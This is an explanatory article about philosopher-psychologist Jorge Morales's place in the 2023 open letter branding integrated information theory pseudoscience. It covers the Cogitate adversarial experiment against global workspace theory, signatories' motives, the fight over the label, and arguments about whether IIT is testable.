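# Jorge Morales and the 2023 dispute over whether integrated information theory is pseudoscience

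## Who is Jorge Morales, and what experiment set off the dispute?

Jorge Morales is a philosopher and psychologist at Northeastern University in Boston. In September 2023 he signed an open letter that called integrated information theory (IIT), a prominent theory of consciousness, pseudoscience. He did not help draft the letter, but he was a contributing author of the expanded version, *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, which Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) published in Nature Neuroscience.

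Morales joined Northeastern University in autumn 2021 as an assistant professor of psychology with a second appointment in philosophy, according to Zambrano's *Meet our new COS Faculty* (2021). The university says his background is in the philosophy of mind.

The letter came about three months after a group of laboratories announced the results of a large brain-imaging experiment that tested IIT against a rival, global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT). Much of the press treated the experiment as a contest with a score.

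### The two theories

IIT starts with experience and then turns to the brain. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist and psychiatrist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, bases it on five axioms, which are statements he considers true of every experience. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) lists them in plain language: an experience is intrinsic to the one who has it, has structure, is rich in information, forms a whole that can't be reduced to its components, and excludes other experiences.

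Tononi then asks what a physical system would have to be like to have such an experience. An experience exists for its subject, not for an onlooker, so he requires the system to have causal power over itself. An experience is also unified, so he requires the system to affect itself as a whole, in a way that its parts taken separately do not. Φ ("phi"), or integrated information, measures this unity, and Tononi takes it to be the quantity of consciousness.

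Suppose two units, A and B, can each be on or off, and at every tick of a clock each copies the other's previous state. If A is on and B is off now, A will be off and B on at the next tick. If we cut the connections and give each unit random input instead of its partner's signal, four next states are equally likely where only one was possible before. By an ordinary measure of information, the cut loses log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The connected pair does something that its units do not do separately, so Φ is above zero.

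Suppose instead that each unit copies only its own previous state. The pair is just as predictable as before, but a cut between A and B changes nothing, because nothing passed between them. Φ is zero, so on Tononi's view the two units don't form a larger whole. The real calculation takes much more computation. It covers causes as well as effects, searches the possible ways of dividing a system for the one that makes the least difference, and then compares overlapping systems to find the one with the highest Φ.

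New Scientist (2018) used the cerebellum as an example of how this might apply to the brain. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells, but its modules work largely independently, so its Φ should be low. A stroke or tumor can in fact destroy the cerebellum without much effect on consciousness, while similar damage to the cortex usually disrupts experience. Tononi and his colleagues think the peak of Φ probably lies in a "hot zone" toward the back of the cortex. They infer this location, which is not in the axioms, partly from anatomy.

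GNWT starts from what consciousness does. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the basic idea in 1988, by analogy with early artificial intelligence systems in which independent programs shared information on a common "blackboard". Stanislas Dehaene, a neuroscientist at the Collège de France, developed it into a theory of the brain. In his theory, many specialized processes run at once outside awareness and compete for a workspace that holds very little.

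When a face appears on a screen, visual areas first process its outline and features unconsciously. If the resulting signal prevails over competing signals, activity surges across a network that includes frontal and parietal cortex, a surge Dehaene calls "ignition". Neurons with long-range connections then broadcast the content to the rest of the brain, making it available for memory, speech and decisions. In Dehaene's view, this availability is consciousness of the face. A face too faint to prevail may still activate the visual areas, but the person will report seeing nothing.

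Experiments had not settled the two camps' disagreement about the front of the brain. Dehaene and others had asked people to report the moment they saw something, and found the prefrontal cortex active at that moment. Critics replied that the activity might come from the act of reporting. Other researchers then tracked perception through eye movements instead of reports, and found the signal at the back of the brain. Their opponents answered that people who stare passively at a screen let their minds wander. Itay Yaron, a doctoral student at Tel Aviv University, surveyed more than 400 published experiments and found that a study's design largely predicted which theory it would support, Quanta Magazine reported.

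### The experiment

The proposed remedy was an adversarial collaboration, a study in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on predictions and on the experiments that will test them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded this one through a $20 million program, and planning began at a workshop in Seattle in March 2018. Three researchers with no stake in either theory, Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, led the work. Their group was called the Cogitate Consortium. A supporter of a third family of theories, the higher-order theories, also attended the workshop, but the participants could not find predictions that distinguished these theories clearly enough from GNWT, so they left them for another project.

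Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published the full results in Nature as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). Dehaene represented GNWT, and Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch represented IIT. The design kept these proponents from collecting or analyzing the data. However, ARC-COGITATE's page about the paper lists Boly as a principal investigator for the Wisconsin site, which supplied some of the recordings, although two other people collected the data there.

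Participants watched a series of pictures, shown one at a time, of faces, objects, letters and "false fonts" (meaningless letter-like shapes). Each category had 20 different examples, in three orientations, and each picture stayed on screen for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. Before each block, the researchers named two targets for participants to look out for, such as a particular face and a particular object. Other faces and objects were then relevant to the task, while letters and false fonts were not. In other blocks, letters and false fonts were relevant instead. This let the researchers look for brain activity that accompanied seeing a picture whether or not it was relevant to the task.

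The consortium tested 256 people with three recording methods:

- 120 people lay in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen. It locates activity well but is slow.
- 102 people had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which reads the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. It is fast but less exact about place.
- 34 epilepsy patients already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. Intracranial recording of this kind is good on both time and place, but only where surgeons have put electrodes.

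The main findings come from fewer people than that. After exclusions, the team used about a third of the MRI and MEG data to tune its methods and reported results from the remaining 73 MRI and 65 MEG participants. The main intracranial analyses of the first two predictions used data from 28 to 31 patients.

Each side staked three predictions, which Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) had published in a protocol four months before the results came out.

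| | IIT | GNWT |
|---|---|---|
| Where can one read off what a person sees? | Best from the back of the cortex; adding prefrontal signals does not help | Prefrontal cortex carries it too, whatever the task |
| How does the brain hold a percept over time? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the experience | A short prefrontal burst when the picture appears and another when it goes, with silence between |
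| Which areas synchronize? | Early visual areas and category-selective areas, throughout the experience | Category-selective areas and prefrontal cortex, briefly |

To test the first prediction, the researchers used decoders, programs that learn which patterns of brain activity go with which pictures and then guess the picture from new activity. They trained the decoders on trials where a category was irrelevant to the task and tested them on trials where it was relevant, and vice versa. In the intracranial data, a decoder told faces from objects more than 95% of the time using activity from the back of the cortex and about 70% of the time using activity from the prefrontal cortex, where chance was 50%. These results fit both theories, but the results for orientation did not. Decoders could tell which way a face was turned from activity at the back of the cortex. Using prefrontal activity,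 they failed with two of the three methods, and with MEG they reached 35% against a chance level of 33%, which stray signal from the back might explain. People see which way a face is turned, so if the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person is conscious of, its activity should contain that information.

IIT narrowly passed the second test. Of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex, 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture. Most face-selective electrodes responded only when the face first appeared, and information about a face's orientation faded after half a second even while the face stayed on screen. GNWT did worse. Many prefrontal electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but none of the 655 showed the predicted pair of bursts. Ferrante and colleagues doubt that their methods were too weak to catch the second burst, because the same analysis found the paired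 bursts in ten electrodes in visual areas. The MEG data did not clearly support either theory on this question.

On the third prediction, the measure of synchrony that both sides had agreed on beforehand supported neither theory. The synchrony it detected was early and brief, and mostly reflected the initial response to the picture. Using a second, exploratory measure, the team then found brief links between category-selective areas and the prefrontal cortex at about the time Dehaene had predicted. The links at the back of the brain were also brief, although Tononi had predicted sustained ones. IIT's supporters have some excuse, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Still, the consortium counts the missing synchrony as the most direct challenge to IIT, and the missing second burst as the most substantial one to GNWT.

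### New York, June 2023

Most people first heard of these results through a stage show. On June 23, 2023, more than 800 people filled an auditorium at New York University for an evening that included rock music and a rap about consciousness, during the annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. Melloni presented the findings on a giant screen, with successes highlighted in green and failures in red, and IIT ended with more green than GNWT. Boly told the audience that the results supported IIT's claim that "posterior cortical areas are sufficient for consciousness". Dehaene did not concede. He later complained that IIT had faced easier tests and that nobody had tested its mathematical core. The consortium largely grants that the experiment did not test the core of either theory.

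Each side also had an explanation for its failures. Boly attributed the missing synchrony to limited sampling. Dehaene suspected that participants' minds had wandered before the pictures disappeared. Kahneman had warned the project's leaders to expect this. In his experience, adversaries do not change their minds, and "their IQ leaps 15 points" when a result is inconvenient.

The 2025 *Nature* paper has the same participants and broad findings as the June 2023 preprint, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues' *An adversarial collaboration to critically evaluate theories of consciousness*. Its wording is slightly more reserved, with results that "align with some predictions" of the two theories where the preprint had "confirm some predictions", and it leaves readers to reach their own verdict.

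The paper also makes the results presented that night in New York look less secure. IIT had done well there on decoding orientation, but the consortium classed the decoding test as non-critical for IIT, whose supporters care about a network's effects on itself rather than what an outside observer can read from it. GNWT had come out ahead on connectivity, but that lead depends on the exploratory measure. Science's *'Adversarial' search for neural basis of consciousness yields first results* (2023) had reported that decoders could not consistently carry over between task and no-task trials outside the back of the brain. In the published analysis, they did carry over in the prefrontal cortex, at least for faces and objects.

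The same evening, Koch lost a bet with the philosopher David Chalmers. In a bar in Bremen in 1998, he had wagered a case of wine that someone would find a specific signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Both men later forgot the exact terms, but a journalist who had interviewed Chalmers the day after the bet still had the tape. On it, Chalmers described the signature as a small set of neurons with a short list of intrinsic properties, probably fewer than ten. According to Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled*, the evidence also had to be "clear". Koch conceded on stage, handed over a 1978 Madeira, and offered the same bet again for 2048, which Chalmers accepted.

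Clear support for IIT probably would not have won Koch the bet. Chalmers had objected in 2018 that Φ is a property of a whole network, whereas the bet was about properties of particular neurons.

Reporters disagreed about which theory, if either, had won. Science wrote of a "qualified victory" for the back-of-the-brain camp, but also quoted Mudrik's view that the data had contradicted key predictions of both theories. The New York Times (2023) called the results mixed and quoted the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said they showed that "neither theory is presently sufficient". Nature and The Economist also covered the story. Megan Peters, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Irvine, objected to coverage that presented the field as a contest between two theories when it has many more. She later co-authored the 2025 comment, as did Morales.

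The open letter went online on September 15, 2023, with 124 signatories, according to Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*. The Conversation's *Nobody knows how consciousness works* traced the letter to coverage of the June results, which the letter does criticize. Koch thinks the results themselves provoked it. Seth disagrees, according to Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from?*, and sees the letter more as a symptom of a field in which "everyone has their own theory".

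## What did the 2023 letter say, and what was Morales's part in it?

The letter grew out of a hostile peer review. Nature had asked Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist then at the RIKEN Center for Brain Science in Japan, to review the Cogitate Consortium's paper. Lau, who has his own theory of consciousness, reviewed it negatively in July 2023, as Zimmer (2025) reported in The New York Times. He thought the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each theory's predictions. In August he posted the review online.

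Megan Peters, whom Lau had once mentored, was in the New York auditorium in June. She objected to the organizers presenting new results to journalists before independent researchers had checked them. Lau began drafting a protest, and Peters joined him. Lau told Snaprud for *Scientists Portrayed as Mass Murderers* (2024), "This has been going on for a decade ..."

Ten people drafted the text, including Lau, Peters, Stephen Fleming, Joseph LeDoux (who studies how the brain processes fear) and Adrian Owen (who has demonstrated awareness in some patients in a vegetative state). The other signatories joined afterwards.

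The letter appeared on September 15 according to Scientific American, but on September 16 according to Snaprud and The Conversation. The earlier date is more likely, because one signatory, Brian Odegaard, wrote on September 21 about "these last 6 days" of online argument. Time zones may explain the discrepancy, since an evening posting in America on the 15th would have fallen on the 16th in Europe and Japan.

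### The text

*The Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness as Pseudoscience* is about a page long and has roughly ten times as many signatories as citations. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer who did his doctorate with Tononi, reproduced and disputed it passage by passage in *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective.

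The drafters began by saying that journalists, including those at Nature and Science, had "celebrated" IIT as a leading theory with experimental support. They complained that this message had reached reporters and the public before a preprint was available, and so before peer review. Hoel answered that a press release at the end of a big project is ordinary practice in science. That is true, but this project also had a stage show with a green-and-red scoreboard, which goes some way beyond a press release.

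The drafters praised the experiment's execution but argued that it had tested only "idiosyncratic predictions made by certain theorists", with no real logical connection to IIT's core ideas. In their view, the results could not show that IIT had been meaningfully tested or that it deserved to be called "dominant", "well-established" or "leading". Hoel called the predictions for both theories overly broad caricatures, loosely tied to the theories and compatible with many others. The two sides were closer on this point than their tone suggests, but the drafters raised the problem only against IIT.

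They then listed consequences of IIT that they expected readers to find unacceptable:

- An inactive grid of connected logic gates, doing no useful computation, could be conscious, "possibly even more so than humans".
- Organoids, which are small clusters of brain tissue grown in a dish, are likely to be conscious.
- So are human fetuses at very early stages of development.
- On some interpretations, even plants may be conscious.

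Because Φ depends on how a system's parts would affect one another, even an inactive grid can score highly. The same reasoning implies that a silent neuron that could fire may contribute to an experience, while a disabled neuron does not. Hoel accepted that the grid is counterintuitive, but said IIT would give it only a bare sense of space, and that the answer varies between the theory's four main versions. He did not think the idea of conscious organoids was wild, and regulators have already considered it.

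The fetus example has a more serious problem. The drafters cited a paper co-written by the philosopher Tim Bayne, who replied in The Conversation that the paper argues the opposite: no major theory, including IIT, places the beginning of consciousness before 26 weeks of gestation. Bayne's account is good evidence of what his own paper argues, and a citation that contradicts the claim it is meant to support matters in so short a text.

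Given IIT's "panpsychist commitments", the drafters wrote, the pseudoscience label "should indeed apply" until the theory "as a whole" is empirically testable. (Panpsychism is the view that consciousness is a basic and widespread feature of the physical world.) They would not count tests of "hand-picked auxiliary components", because other theories share those components or scientists already know them to be true. Hoel also disputed the premise that IIT is panpsychist. He wrote that in IIT only the systems with the most integrated information are conscious, so most things are not.

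This sentence is milder than the letter's title, which has no "until". Read literally, it means that a test of the whole theory would remove the label. By 2025 the group no longer left that possibility open. *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* calls IIT's core claims "untestable even in principle" in its abstract.

The drafters did not define science or pseudoscience, which was widely criticized, according to the Blog of the APA's *In Defense of Scientifically and Philosophically not Politically Critiquing Neurobiological Theories* (2023). After the release, they added a note at the top of the letter promising a fuller explanation in an article.

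In the letter's last paragraph, the drafters said they expected direct effects on the care of coma patients if scientists proved IIT, or if the public merely believed they had. They also expected effects on debates about AI sentience and its regulation, stem cell research, testing on animals and organoids, and abortion. Hoel asked whether the signatories really meant that a theory becomes misinformation when its implications are politically awkward. A more charitable reading is that they wanted stronger evidence where more depends on it, but they did not say so explicitly. It is harder to answer Bayne's objection that other theories of consciousness also have ethical implications, and that some versions of them are just as radical.

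The drafters conceded in the same paragraph that the signatories' consensus was not that IIT and its variants "decidedly lack intellectual merit". This does not grant that IIT has merit, but it means that a person could sign the letter while thinking parts of IIT were worth pursuing, and at least one signatory did.

### Morales among the signatories

Morales is in the alphabetical list of people who signed after the ten drafters. He therefore endorsed the letter, but nothing indicates that he helped write it or choose its examples.

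Morales was still on the list when the expanded version came out in March 2025 under the collective name "IIT-Concerned". Bernard Baars, whose workspace idea GNWT builds on, and the philosophers Patricia Churchland and Henry Shevlin signed in 2023 but are not on the 2025 list. The new names include the neuroscientist Partha Mitra. The lists don't include reasons, so a missing name does not show that someone changed their mind.

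The group had also argued over the word "pseudoscience" in the title of the longer article. Lau told Snaprud in June 2024 that they had voted to keep the word in the article. Renzo Lanfranco, a signatory at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, wanted to keep it in the text but perhaps not in the title. The published title uses "unscientific" instead. Lau gave no breakdown of the vote, so the result doesn't show what Morales preferred.

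There is no known statement by Morales explaining why he signed. Northeastern University's news page about the 2025 comment has only the abstract and a link.

Other signatories did explain why they signed, but their reasons varied so much that it would be unwise to guess at Morales's. Odegaard, who runs a laboratory at the University of Florida, signed the letter without drafting it, as Morales did. He published the fullest account in PAC Lab's *Statement on the IIT Letter*. "Across the 124 authors," he wrote, "you'll probably find 124 different motivations".

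The first of Morales's two reasons was publicity. He had helped run a workshop on explaining consciousness research to the press without hyperbole, and he thought IIT's proponents had failed to do so for about 15 years. He worried that the public would come to believe, for example, that photodiodes are conscious. He also worried about students deciding whether to pursue a doctorate in the subject.

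His second reason was both scientific and practical. Odegaard was helping to introduce consciousness researchers to American funding agencies, including the National Science Foundation and military research offices, and he asked himself what he could honestly tell them about Φ. He cited Jake Hanson, who had argued that Φ is not mathematically well defined. He also complained that IIT's supporters place consciousness at the back of the cortex while ignoring hunger, pain and smell.

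Odegaard signed the letter but placed IIT "right on the edge" of what he considers worth discussing, and he expected other signatories to cringe at that. He valued experiments the theory had inspired, including Marcello Massimini's work on predicting outcomes for brain-injured patients. He thought the letter had too few citations and too little substantive criticism, and hoped the drafters would revise it. He also said he had lost sleep and received an email warning of "personal and professional consequences".

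Lanfranco's reasons were different, judging by the X posts that Venugopal collected in *IIT flame war*. He was concerned that nobody can test IIT's core assumptions, and he compared the theory to psychoanalysis. He did not consider its openness to panpsychism a problem in itself, whereas Odegaard ended his statement by begging colleagues to stop treating panpsychism as one of the field's best ideas. Another signatory, Ken Miller, objected to how IIT's supporters deal with counterexamples. When told that the theory makes arrays of logic gates conscious, they accept the result, and Miller argued that by doing so they have given the word "consciousness" a private meaning.

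Felipe De Brigard, a philosopher and neuroscientist at Duke University, concluded that IIT is a metaphysical theory and that philosophers should debate it as one. He said on CogNation's *The IIT controversy with Felipe De Brigard* that he came to his view partly over dinner with Tononi, whom he met at a conference in December 2018. Tononi struck him as more like Descartes than an experimental scientist, because he was looking for truths about experience that nobody can doubt. De Brigard also saw huge gaps between IIT's picture of consciousness, its mathematics and the brain, which left room for too many after-the-fact explanations. He had pressed Tononi on which physical units the theory is about, neurons or something larger, and was still unsure of the answer. The philosopher Philip Goff, in The Conversation's *Consciousness*, suspected that IIT's partly philosophical justification was an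 unspoken factor in the quarrel.

### The fight over the word

Many people who had doubts about IIT still objected to the label. David Chalmers, who had won the bet with Koch in June, made the best-known complaint in a September 18 post that ScienceAlert reproduced. He wrote that IIT has many problems, but that "pseudoscience" was "like dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute", and he expected the damage to spread well beyond IIT. In a remark quoted in Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*, he added that when scientists say loudly enough that IIT is pseudoscience, many policymakers hear that all consciousness research is pseudoscience.

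There is some anecdotal evidence that this happened. A few weeks after the letter, one of Liad Mudrik's doctoral students at Tel Aviv University defended her dissertation before a neurobiologist from outside the field. According to Mudrik, who had helped lead the Cogitate experiment, the neurobiologist's first question was why they were talking about consciousness at all, since "we've just heard that it's pseudoscience".

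Lau's reply to Chalmers was mostly about the metaphor, which he called extremely insensitive in Japan, where he lived. Some of the signatories worked at New York University, where Chalmers is a professor, and Lau said Chalmers had likened a junior colleague's academic opinion to mass murder. When he met Mudrik in Tokyo in 2024, Lau granted that the letter had a downside, but he thought young researchers needed to know what they were getting into. Garret Merriam, a Daily Nous reader, offered a better answer to Chalmers. He argued that a field earns trust by publicly criticizing its own weak theories, particularly the popular ones, provided the criticism is fair.

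Anil Seth, who does not support IIT, called the accusation "inflammatory". He feared that readers would see it as policing by authority, and that some would use it as an excuse to dismiss IIT without forming their own view of the theory. Lau asked why, in that case, Seth was offering his own opinion. Lau argued that expert opinion matters in public, and that the letter was meant to correct untruthful promotion rather than to review the scientific debate.

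The signatories' names did matter to some readers. In *Integrated information theory as pseudoscience?* (2023), the SelfAwarePatterns blogger was unsure about the label but thought the list would make it harder for IIT's promoters to present it as the leading theory. Lau had hoped for a similar effect. He told Scientific American that he did not expect consensus, but wanted young researchers, editors and funders to know that "a significant minority" of the field would put their names to the charge of pseudoscience.

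Lau also supplied the definition of pseudoscience that the letter lacked. At first he described it as something with little scientific support that "masquerades" as established. In a longer version, from a follow-up article that Nicole Rust quoted in *Elaboration of "leading theory of consciousness is pseudoscience"*, the claims are important and far-reaching, lack scientific support and probably won't gain it in the foreseeable future, and masquerade as tested and established. He wrote that, by this standard, belief in a flat Earth is in a sense less harmful than IIT, because major newspapers and journals don't keep presenting a flat Earth as a leading theory.

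In the letter, the label depends on whether anyone can test the whole theory. Under Lau's definition it also depends on how people advertise the theory, so IIT could stop being pseudoscience if its supporters spoke more modestly. James Ladyman, a philosopher of science at the University of Bristol, disagreed in an interview with Wilson (2023), in *Theory of consciousness branded 'pseudoscience' by neuroscientists*. He said that exaggeration by some people does not make a theory pseudoscience, and that IIT looked to him like a serious attempt to understand consciousness. Ladyman seems right, because overselling is the fault of the people who do it, and the case against the theory itself has to rest on testability.

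IIT's two best-known defenders, Koch and Tononi, said little that month. Koch told Scientific American that IIT is a theory and "therefore may be empirically wrong". He said it makes its assumptions very clear, for example that consciousness has a physical basis and that mathematics can measure it. Tononi did not respond to Wilson's requests for comment. When Snaprud asked him about the accusation the following year, he said only that "some people accuse others of their own sins".

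### Had the press oversold IIT?

The drafters had accused the media of spreading "scientific misinformation", and Hoel checked the five news articles they cited. He reported that all five described the results as ambiguous. The Economist came closest to declaring a winner, saying that IIT "seemed to have won on points", but its reporter added that some data remained to be analyzed. None of the articles contained the words "dominant" or "well-established". Two used "leading" to describe both theories.

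That is a good answer on the June coverage. But the drafters also wrote that IIT's proponents had been making such claims for years, and the signatories had better evidence for that. Odegaard quoted Koch calling IIT "the only really promising fundamental theory of consciousness" in The New York Times in 2010, and "the only dominant theory we have of consciousness" on NBC News in 2017. Rival theories with experimental support existed on both dates. Hoel accepted that one could argue IIT gets more coverage than it should, though he thought its ambition explained the interest. Hoel's check would have weakened the drafters' case much less if they had built it on the older quotations.

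Whether IIT counts as a "leading" theory is a separate question. Bayne cited a survey of consciousness researchers from 2018 and 2019, in which almost half called IIT probably or definitely promising, and a count that ranked it the third most discussed theory in the scientific literature. Lau did not deny that academics take IIT seriously, but he asked which came first, their acceptance or the "popular noise" that forced them to acknowledge it. The survey can't answer that because it was conducted after more than a decade of publicity.

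Lau's wider complaint was about how consciousness research is funded. He told Snaprud that public agencies have spent relatively little on it, so researchers depend on private foundations. These include the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which paid for the Cogitate experiment, and Tiny Blue Dot, whose chief scientist is Koch. In Lau's account, press attention helps attract such donors, which gives researchers a reason to court journalists, who then simplify and exaggerate. He blamed this arrangement more than any one person. Mitra, who did not sign the 2023 letter, made a similar point in a comment on Daily Nous, writing that there would have been no debate without the "megaphone" of science journalism.

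Chalmers, who had helped organize the June event, later partly conceded the critics' point about it. He told Snaprud that the organizers had hoped the anniversary of the bet would attract public attention, and had succeeded "perhaps a little too well". Some articles had presented the theories as winners and losers, which he thought helped set off the controversy. In hindsight, he thought it might have been better to release the results quietly first.

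By then Lau had given up on the field. He told Mudrik in Tokyo that it was "doomed" because promotion now counted for more than scientific merit, and that he no longer wanted to train young researchers for it. He was moving to South Korea to run a brain-imaging laboratory, where he planned to study the brain without using the concept of consciousness.

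## Is integrated information theory untestable?

In 2023 the critics wanted to call IIT pseudoscience until someone could test the whole theory. Eighteen months later, in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, they argued that its core claims are "untestable even in principle", which is much harder to show. They concede that a theory can be scientific even if current methods can't test its predictions, so they need to show that no future method could help, not just that nobody can measure Φ in a brain today.

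They also narrowed their charge to IIT's axioms and its claim that consciousness is identical to integrated information. They accept that research merely inspired by IIT, such as work on the complexity of brain activity during sleep, is scientific.

### From axioms to a formula

Klincewicz and colleagues doubt Tononi's claim that the axioms are irrefutable, because the axioms have changed between versions of the theory. The axioms also don't lead to a single formula for Φ. Getting from "experience is unified" to a number requires further assumptions, and the formula has changed too.

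This complaint is old. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in a blog post, *Integrated Information Theory*, that another commentator, Virgil Griffith, agreed "110%" that the missing derivation was "a pothole in the theory".

The current version, IIT 4.0, does give a definite recipe. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, set it out for small networks of on-off units:

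1. Find the past state and the future state that the network's present state constrains most strongly.
2. For every permitted way of cutting the network, calculate how much cause–effect power it loses, and count the connections the cut severs.
3. Choose the cut with the smallest loss per severed connection.
4. Report the total loss from that cut, up to a fixed ceiling.

The result is φ (lower-case phi), which measures the extent to which the network forms a single whole. A further calculation gives Φ (capital phi), taking into account the network's parts and how their causes and effects overlap.

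The recipe chooses a cut by one quantity and reports another, so a tiny change in a network can make φ jump. In one four-unit network, φ was 1.13 bits, and an arbitrarily small drop in one unit's reliability lowered it to 0.33. He and colleagues found 849 such jumps in 400 random networks. The full cause–effect structure was much steadier, changing by only 0.02% in the same example. Still, the choice of rule matters a good deal. In *Integrated Information Theory Wiki*, a guide for newcomers, IIT's own team (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2024) listed the question of why they adjust φ in this way when searching for the right cut, and marked the answer "in development".

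None of this makes IIT untestable, since researchers could test each formula as it is proposed. But it undercuts the claim that Φ follows from truths nobody can doubt. It also means a failed formula need not count against the axioms, because Tononi can keep them and derive another.

### Can anyone calculate Φ for a brain?

The obvious test of IIT would be to measure Φ in people. Klincewicz and colleagues argue that this is impossible in principle, and say that IIT's proponents readily admit it.

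Aaronson used a simplified version of the problem in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* in 2014, and it shows how large the problem is. Finding Φ requires finding the weakest way to divide a system into two parts. Each of n units can go on either side, which gives 2ⁿ arrangements. Swapping the two sides changes nothing, so only half of these are different, and one of those puts every unit on the same side. That leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to split the system.

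A system of five units can be split in two in 15 ways, and a system of 20 units in 524,287 ways. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, which can be split in about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways. A computer that checked a billion billion splits per second would need roughly 10⁵⁵ times the age of the universe to finish.

IIT's own cuts are more complex, because a cut can block A's influence on B while leaving B's influence on A intact. A four-unit network has 150 of them instead of 7, and a five-unit network has 1,061 instead of 15. The calculation also has to cover every smaller system within the network. Larissa Albantakis, who works on IIT at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) that the computations are intractable for anything but very small networks. The wiki's list of frequent questions includes why Φ is "impossible to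 calculate for systems larger than a few units".

However, the calculation is possible in principle for any finite network whose workings are known, even if it would take hopelessly long. Exact quantum-mechanical calculations are also impractical for large molecules, so chemists rely on small molecules and approximations. If this were the whole argument, it would show only an enormous practical difficulty.

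The critics' better point in the same passage is that IIT requires a comparison across every scale of space and time, for example from the quantum scale to brain regions and from nanoseconds to days. A search over cuts is finite only once the units are settled. De Brigard had pressed Tononi on what the units are and was still unsure of the answer afterward.

φ is also hard to measure, because an experimenter has to know how the network behaves from each of its possible states. He and colleagues studied how much data this takes. With full access to a simulated four-unit network, their best method needed a median of about 39,000 observed transitions to establish that φ was above 1.004 bits. When they left one of the four units unrecorded, the same data were compatible with values from 0 to 1.13 bits, nearly the whole possible range, however long the experiment ran. Intervening on the hidden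 units can help, and establishing a minimum for φ is often more realistic than finding its exact value, but the networks studied had only four or five units.

The comparison with chemistry is also flawed because chemists can check their predictions about small molecules in a laboratory, while researchers who calculate Φ for a handful of logic gates can't find out whether the gates are conscious. Researchers can ask a person what she experiences, but they can't calculate her Φ. Albantakis accepts part of this argument when she writes that researchers can validate theories of consciousness only in healthy adults who can report their experiences. She proposes using small models to learn which kinds of wiring matter, and then looking for the consequences in human brains.

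### Conscious grids

The critics also return to the letter's example of inactive grids of logic gates, which would be conscious under IIT. According to Klincewicz and colleagues, this consciousness has no observable consequences, so claiming that a grid has it is no different from saying that the grid has a soul.

Aaronson argued that, under IIT, a simple circuit for correcting errors in data would, if large enough, be far more conscious than a human being. Tononi has never treated this conclusion as an embarrassment. He sent Aaronson a 14-page rebuttal entitled "Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider (or, the conscious grid)", which Aaronson published in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. IIT's supporters have since made the grid part of their case, arguing that its cause–effect structure mirrors the way space feels extended, with regions that overlap, contain one another and join up.

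Albantakis answers the wider objection by pointing out that any complete theory of consciousness will have a simplest system that meets its conditions. For the workspace theory, critics have proposed a network of two peripheral neurons connected to a tiny recurrent workspace. Supporters of that theory generally refuse to call such a network conscious, but they haven't said exactly what it lacks. Albantakis considers it unscientific to add a minimum size or a requirement of living tissue merely to avoid an awkward result.

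This reply seems fair, though limited. Physicists accept what general relativity implies about the inside of a black hole, which nobody can observe, because the theory has passed tests elsewhere. A strange implication about grids could be reasonable to accept for the same reason. But IIT would first need strong evidence from studies of people that consciousness is integrated information, which it doesn't yet have.

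The critics overstate their case when they list "the entire cosmos is suffused with sentience" among the claims that IIT asserts or entails. They took the phrase from a collection of statements about IIT by its promoters. But under IIT most things are not conscious, as Hoel had objected in response to the letter. Nautilus gave tables and chairs as examples.

### Which experiments on people count?

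The best-known practical result associated with IIT is the Perturbational Complexity Index. To measure it, researchers send a brief magnetic pulse into the cortex and record the electrical response across the scalp. The index is high when the response is widespread and varied. It falls in dreamless sleep and under general anesthesia, and it can help doctors assess patients who can't respond. Boly (2026), in *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, described it as moving toward clinical use.

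Klincewicz and colleagues don't dispute any of this, but deny that it supports IIT. The index doesn't measure Φ, and almost any sensible measure of complexity would be higher in a waking brain. Other theories predict the same difference. Waking people also differ from people in a coma in many ways besides being conscious, and much brain activity during wakefulness is unconscious.

The critics are right that the index can't favor IIT over its rivals. Still, it would have counted against IIT if deeply anesthetized brains had given more complex responses than awake ones. The critics also write that to become scientific, IIT would need a measure derived directly from its mathematics, as physicists derive a pendulum's velocity from an equation. That condition is demanding, but setting it fits poorly with their claim that nothing could test the theory even in principle.

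The Cogitate experiment raises the same question, because IIT's predictions about the back of the cortex don't follow from its axioms alone. Tononi and his colleagues reason that dense, grid-like local connections should produce high Φ. They conjecture that the back of the cortex has more of this wiring, while much of the prefrontal cortex looks more like a patchwork of separate columns. They then predict where decoders should work and which areas should synchronize. If a prediction fails, the anatomical assumptions or the recording method may be at fault. When the predicted sustained synchrony did not appear, IIT's supporters suggested that it might occur at lower frequencies than they had named.

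Joel Snyder, a corresponding author on the 2025 comment, told Zimmer that other theories could have generated the same predictions, so the experiment was not a precise test of either side. The IIT Wiki counts two of the theory's three predictions as supported. Both can be true, because the experiment tested a conjecture about where consciousness arises in the human brain, not whether consciousness is integrated information. IIT's supporters still had something to lose, since Tononi and Koch helped develop the predictions, according to the contributions list for the paper by Ferrante and colleagues.

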